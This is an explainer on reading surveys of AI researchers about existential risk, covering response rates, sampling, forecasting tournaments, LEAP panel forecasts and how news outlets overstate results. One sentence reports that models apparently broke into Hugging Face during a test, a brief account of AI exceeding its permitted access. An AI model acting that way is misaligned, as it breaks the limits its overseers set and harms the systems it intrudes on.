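The most direct approach is to vary people's exposure at random. Field tried this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

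Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear effect of any reading. He takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to change. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

The experiment was too small to show much more than that. 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the margin of error on the difference between a warning and the baseline would be about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, so a reading that closed a fifth of that gap could easily have gone undetected. Reading for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for months of study, and people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to contradict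 themselves.

The Harvard poll of March 2026 measured the effect of a much longer exposure. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of MIRI, who argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. A moderated conversation of about 35 minutes followed, in which Greg Kestin of Harvard raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper on the results. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

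The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. This sounds dramatic, but people chose from ranges, and the median simply moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people had previously heard about the subject:

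| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

These results fit the idea that hearing the arguments raises concern among newcomers. But attendees who already knew the arguments arrived no more worried than the others, whereas in Field's survey the people who knew the arguments were more worried. The difference may come from who attended, since people who know little about AI risk but spend an evening hearing about it are probably more worried than most people who know little about it.

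Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped to see. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only afterwards, when the talk might have changed how much people thought they had known. Nobody checked whether the change in estimates lasted until the following week.

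A stronger experiment would recruit AI researchers for a paid seminar without revealing the topic, then randomly assign them to a session on catastrophic risk or one on something unrelated. A third group could hear the best case against worrying about catastrophe. Everyone would answer the same questions three months later, when the atmosphere in the room should matter less. If both the session on risk and the sceptical one raised people's estimates, then merely thinking about the subject would be having an effect. If the estimates moved in opposite directions, the arguments would be the likelier cause.

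## Deciding how far the results generalise

ESPAI's 2024 wave describes only what 1,580 people thought in December 2024. Anyone who quotes it to show how dangerous AI is today makes four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence: from respondents to everyone invited, from everyone invited to the whole field, from December 2024 to the present, and from researchers' opinions to the actual risk.

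### From the respondents to everyone invited

This inference is safe only if the people who replied think like the people who didn't, or differ from them by a known amount. It became harder to justify in 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, and received 2,052 responses (10%, down from 15% in the previous wave). It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

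AI Impacts removed 472 responses, 23% of the total, because they came from people invited by mistake. This makes the response rate harder to interpret, because the relevant rate is the one among people who belonged on the list. That rate was still about 10% if 23% of the invitations were also mistaken, but about 13% if 40% were.

AI Impacts again asked three versions of its question about extinction or severe disempowerment. When it combined them, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. This is so close to half that we can't tell what most of the invited researchers think. The true share would be below half if people who give at least 10% were just over 4% more likely to reply than everyone else. We can much more safely say that at least a quarter of those invited would give 10% or more, since that would be false only if such people were more than three times as likely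 to reply. For comparison, the 2023 claim that at least half of those invited would give "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5% holds unless people with that view were more than 37% more likely to reply.

### From those invited to the whole field

"AI researchers" can mean a much larger group than the one AI Impacts writes to. The UCL team's list contained 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers, compared with about 21,800 names on ESPAI's 2023 list. Even if the UCL list included everyone on ESPAI's, ESPAI would have left out 87% of it. In that case, even if we knew that 51% of authors at the six venues give at least 10%, the share on the UCL list could be anywhere from 7% to 94%, depending on how the people ESPAI left out would answer.

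The true range is surely narrower. A researcher who has only posted preprints probably doesn't think very differently from one with a paper at NeurIPS, and the median answers to ESPAI's extinction questions stayed the same when the survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023. But this argument assumes that researchers outside the list resemble those on it, which is more plausible for some groups than for others. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts considers researchers at the leading AI companies under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on. If so, the list may represent the industry a little worse in every wave, even though AI Impacts hasn't changed its rule for inclusion.

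The easiest solution is not to generalise to all AI researchers. "Researchers who published at six leading AI venues" is clumsier than "AI researchers", but it describes a large and knowledgeable group whose opinions are worth having.

### From 2023 to 2024

The median answer to the general extinction question doubled, from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts used the same six venues and almost the same questions in both years, so a change of wording is an unlikely explanation. The other results moved much less:

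| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general extinction question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general extinction question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10%, three versions combined | about 46.5% | 51% |
| Mean, three versions combined | about 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 2116 | 2098 |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 70% | 72% |

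(The combined figures for 2023 are averages of the three versions, weighted by the number of answers to each.)

The doubled median exaggerates the change, because it would already have doubled in 2023 if another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%. The share who gave at least 10% rose by about 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The combined mean rose by about 1.6 points, only slightly more than its margin of error. The rise is small, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

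A change in who responded could explain the whole rise. Suppose that nobody's opinion changed and that the 2023 respondents were representative. If 11% of the people who assign a probability of at least 10% replied in 2024, and 9.2% of everyone else did, the survey would have produced exactly the observed rise. The overall response rate fell by a third, so a slightly larger fall among people who find the subject uninteresting would not be surprising.

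AI Impacts' removal of some people is a less likely explanation for the rise. It could account for the rise only if about 31% of those people had answered 10% or more, and if the 2023 sample had contained just as many similar people who were not removed.

The field's membership also changes. Some authors who published in 2023 weren't on the previous list, and some who were on it had stopped publishing. If the newcomers are more worried, concern in the field has increased, but that doesn't mean individual researchers have changed their minds.

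Some of the other answers count against the idea that more anxious people replied in 2024. If they had, we would expect more concern about everything, but the share with "substantial" or "extreme" concern about false information fell from 86% to 83%, and the share concerned about manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Respondents' forecasting HLMI sooner also suggests a real change of opinion, since people who expect powerful AI sooner expect less time to find solutions. But people who expect HLMI soon may also be keener to answer a survey about it.

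### What would separate changed minds from changed respondents

The best test is to compare the answers of people who took both surveys. AI Impacts sends private links, so it could match their answers if it has kept the records. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a comparison of this kind. It describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two large machine-learning conferences, whose organisers also resurveyed people who had taken ESPAI in 2016. The new respondents gave forecasts similar to those from 2016. Among the people who answered both times, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

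AI Impacts might also have too few repeat respondents to detect a small change. Suppose 200 people answered the extinction question in both 2023 and 2024, and that 15% of them raised their estimate from below 10% to 10% or more while 10% did the reverse. The share giving an estimate of at least 10% would rise by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The organisers would need more than 400 repeat respondents to detect a change that small. People who agree to take the same survey twice may also be unusually interested in it.

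A second analysis would weight the 2024 respondents to match those of 2023 in region, career stage, employer and how much thought they had given to AI's impacts. If the rise disappeared, a change in the mix of respondents would probably explain it. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher extinction estimates in 2023. If 60% of them give an estimate of at least 10%, compared with 40% of everyone else, their share of the respondents would have to grow by more than 20 points to produce the whole rise, which would be easy to see in the data. Weighting would still miss a change in the kind of person who replies within each group.

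Until someone publishes such analyses, the fairest summary is that the respondents of 2024 were slightly more worried than those of 2023.

The results were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. It had collected the answers in December 2024, and much had happened since then that might change researchers' opinions. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The 2024 wave can't show whether such events made researchers more worried. A newspaper reporting in September 2026 what "AI researchers believe" should at least add "in late 2024".

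### From opinion to the actual risk

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would show the actual risk only if the researchers' estimates were accurate, and other well-informed people give very different estimates.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues showed how different in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they ran from June to October 2022. They asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, discuss them in teams and revise their forecasts. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 were experts on particular risks. These are the median probabilities they gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100:

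| Group | People in the group | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 32 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 15 | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. The participants had months to persuade one another and were rewarded for good arguments, but the gap between the groups barely narrowed. It is therefore unlikely that one side simply hadn't heard the other's case.

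How the organisers recruited each group explains some of the difference. They looked for experts through organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, research laboratories, and advertisements on blogs and social media. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers could not have chosen either group for its accuracy about extinction. Many of the experts had probably chosen their work because they were worried, and the superforecasters had earned their title through accuracy mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so.

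The two numbers can't both be close to the truth. A survey of AI researchers, however well run, is better evidence of what one of these groups believes than of which group is right.

### How experts' short-term forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's other forecasts can now be checked. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the results that year and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions it could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

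The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel produces more evidence of this kind by asking experts, superforecasters and the public for specific forecasts and later comparing them with events. In spring 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The institute reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The median expert gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

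The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Slightly more than doubling, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, would take about eight months, but slightly more than doubling again, to 8 hours, would take three or four years. The experts might have had good reasons to expect this, or they might have been reluctant to extend a steep trend. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

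Averages can also hide how little experts agree, even about events that anyone will be able to check. The expert panel in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward for each solution. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

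### Why a forecasting record says little about extinction

If experts have underestimated AI progress, they may have underestimated the risk too, because there will be less time to make powerful systems safe. This argument is reasonable, but it needs an extra assumption about how speed affects danger. Experts who were too pessimistic about what AI can do may also have been too pessimistic about using AI to find faults in other AI systems. We can't tell from the mistake about progress which effect is larger.

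Accuracy about unlikely events is also very hard to test. Suppose we want to know who judges rare disasters better, the people who say 3% or the people who say 0.38%. If disasters that the first group rates at 3% really do happen 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 independent ones will happen. We would therefore need about 100 cases before the absence of any disaster became strong evidence against the higher estimate. A forecasting panel cannot collect 100 questions about events that resemble an AI takeover, as it could about software.

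Insider.gr reports that in late spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the probability of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Bloomberg article it summarises calls the institute's polls the best attempt the writer knows of to forecast AI's future, partly because the institute measures accuracy over time. Those measurements are a good reason to trust the panel's forecasts about the length of software tasks, but the disaster forecast that appears alongside them has no accuracy record of its own.

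### Do researchers have any special authority?

Critics of expert surveys argue that AI researchers have no special ability to predict the future, since AI's effect on humanity may depend on politics as much as on technology.

Katja Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she argues that policy depends on guesses anyway. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is guessing about its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. Grace would rather use trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. Where they don't, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

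She is right that doing nothing is also a bet, but her reply doesn't show that AI researchers' guesses are the ones to use, and that choice can change the decision. Suppose a government measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, at a cost equal to 0.1% of everything extinction would destroy. If the risk is 3%, as the tournament's AI experts thought, the benefit is 0.3%, three times the cost. If the risk is 0.38%, the benefit is only 0.038% and the measure isn't worth it. A measure that cost a tenth as much would be worthwhile on either estimate, so some decisions don't depend on whose guess is better.

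Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, and often responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact figures. This is sensible. If many of the people who build a technology think it might kill everyone, that is a good reason to investigate, even if their percentages are no more accurate than anyone else's.

### How reports go further than the survey

Portfolio.hu's article about the 2024 wave explains the response rate, the missing company researchers and the uncertainty of such estimates, but its teaser says that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The teaser generalises from the respondents to everyone invited, and then to the whole field. That half was about 760 people, equal to 4% of the number of addresses AI Impacts wrote to.

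A headline can also present an opinion as a fact about the world. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* makes a median sound like the researchers' joint conclusion. Its first sentence says they gave a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the 2023 question about losing control had a median of 10%, and the 5% came from the more general questions. Gizmodo quotes the researchers' warning that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" only after treating them as one in the headline and opening.

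Reports sometimes make experts sound less worried than they were. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says the Delphi study of 272 experts found a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm within five years. But Saeri and colleagues found that the experts gave each of 18 risks a probability of more than 10%. The chance that at least one of them happens can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, and could be much higher. It would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, but they aren't independent, so 85% isn't a reliable estimate either.

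The panel put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, even with practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates are not forecasts of the end of humanity, which is the subject of NDTV's headline.

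### How LEAP corrected its 23%

Survey organisers can make the same kind of mistake, as LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress shows. LEAP's members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually vote for each. The predictions covered only these three scenarios because "none of these" was not an option.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from the probability of the scenario, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute first reported it. Suppose one panellist is certain that reality will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will consider the rapid one closer. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another panellist might give the rapid scenario a 10% chance of coming true. If it does, he expects 80% of the panel to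 recognise it, and if it doesn't, he expects 15% to choose it anyway. His answer would be about 22%, more than twice the probability he gives the scenario.

After readers objected, the institute rewrote the sentence. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will say the state of AI "most closely mirrors" a rapid scenario. This is harder to read, but it is what the experts forecast. The earlier wording had already spread, however, and people who copy a result from a summary rarely check whether it has been corrected. In December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) told readers of his blog that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

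### A sentence to copy and a checklist

A good citation includes who answered, when, how many replied and what the question was. For ESPAI's 2024 wave, it could read:

A December 2024 survey invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% of them replied. Of 1,489 respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

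This makes none of the four inferences. Readers have most of the information they need to judge whether they should make them.

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll is a useful example for a checklist because its results look much like ESPAI's even though it was much smaller. The details come from two news articles, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Romanian) and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (French).

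| What to check | The Cybernews poll |
|---|---|
| Who could take part? | People who had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. A student with one unreviewed paper could qualify. |
| How did they get in, and how many declined? | Playtech mentions neither, so its readers can't calculate a response rate or rule out that volunteers with strong opinions dominated. |
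| How much could chance change the result? | By about 10 percentage points for a share near 50%, even if the 103 people were a random sample. |
| What was the exact question? | About 64% found a major risk to humanity within five years "very" or "somewhat" plausible, but the question was about AI that can improve itself. Alliancy's introduction leaves out this condition. |
| What was in the news? | The poll ran from 1 to 9 October, about a month after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. |
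| Does the claim involve a change over time? | One poll can't show a trend. A comparison with ESPAI would change the population, the questions and the year all at once. |
| Is the claim about opinion or about the risk? | More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. This describes what they believe. |

In a subheading, Alliancy reports that more than one researcher in two wants to ease off. That figure combines the 39.2% who would slow the development of the most advanced systems with the 15.7% who would suspend it temporarily. These percentages match 40 and 16 people out of 102, or 55% together. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would put the true share anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so the poll doesn't establish a majority among the researchers it could have reached, let alone among all AI researchers.

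Playtech cautions readers that the poll doesn't represent a scientific consensus. The poll is still reasonable evidence that some published AI researchers want to slow down, and that these respondents more often named human misuse of AI (39 people) than AI systems with the wrong goals (21 people) as the greatest danger of the next decade.
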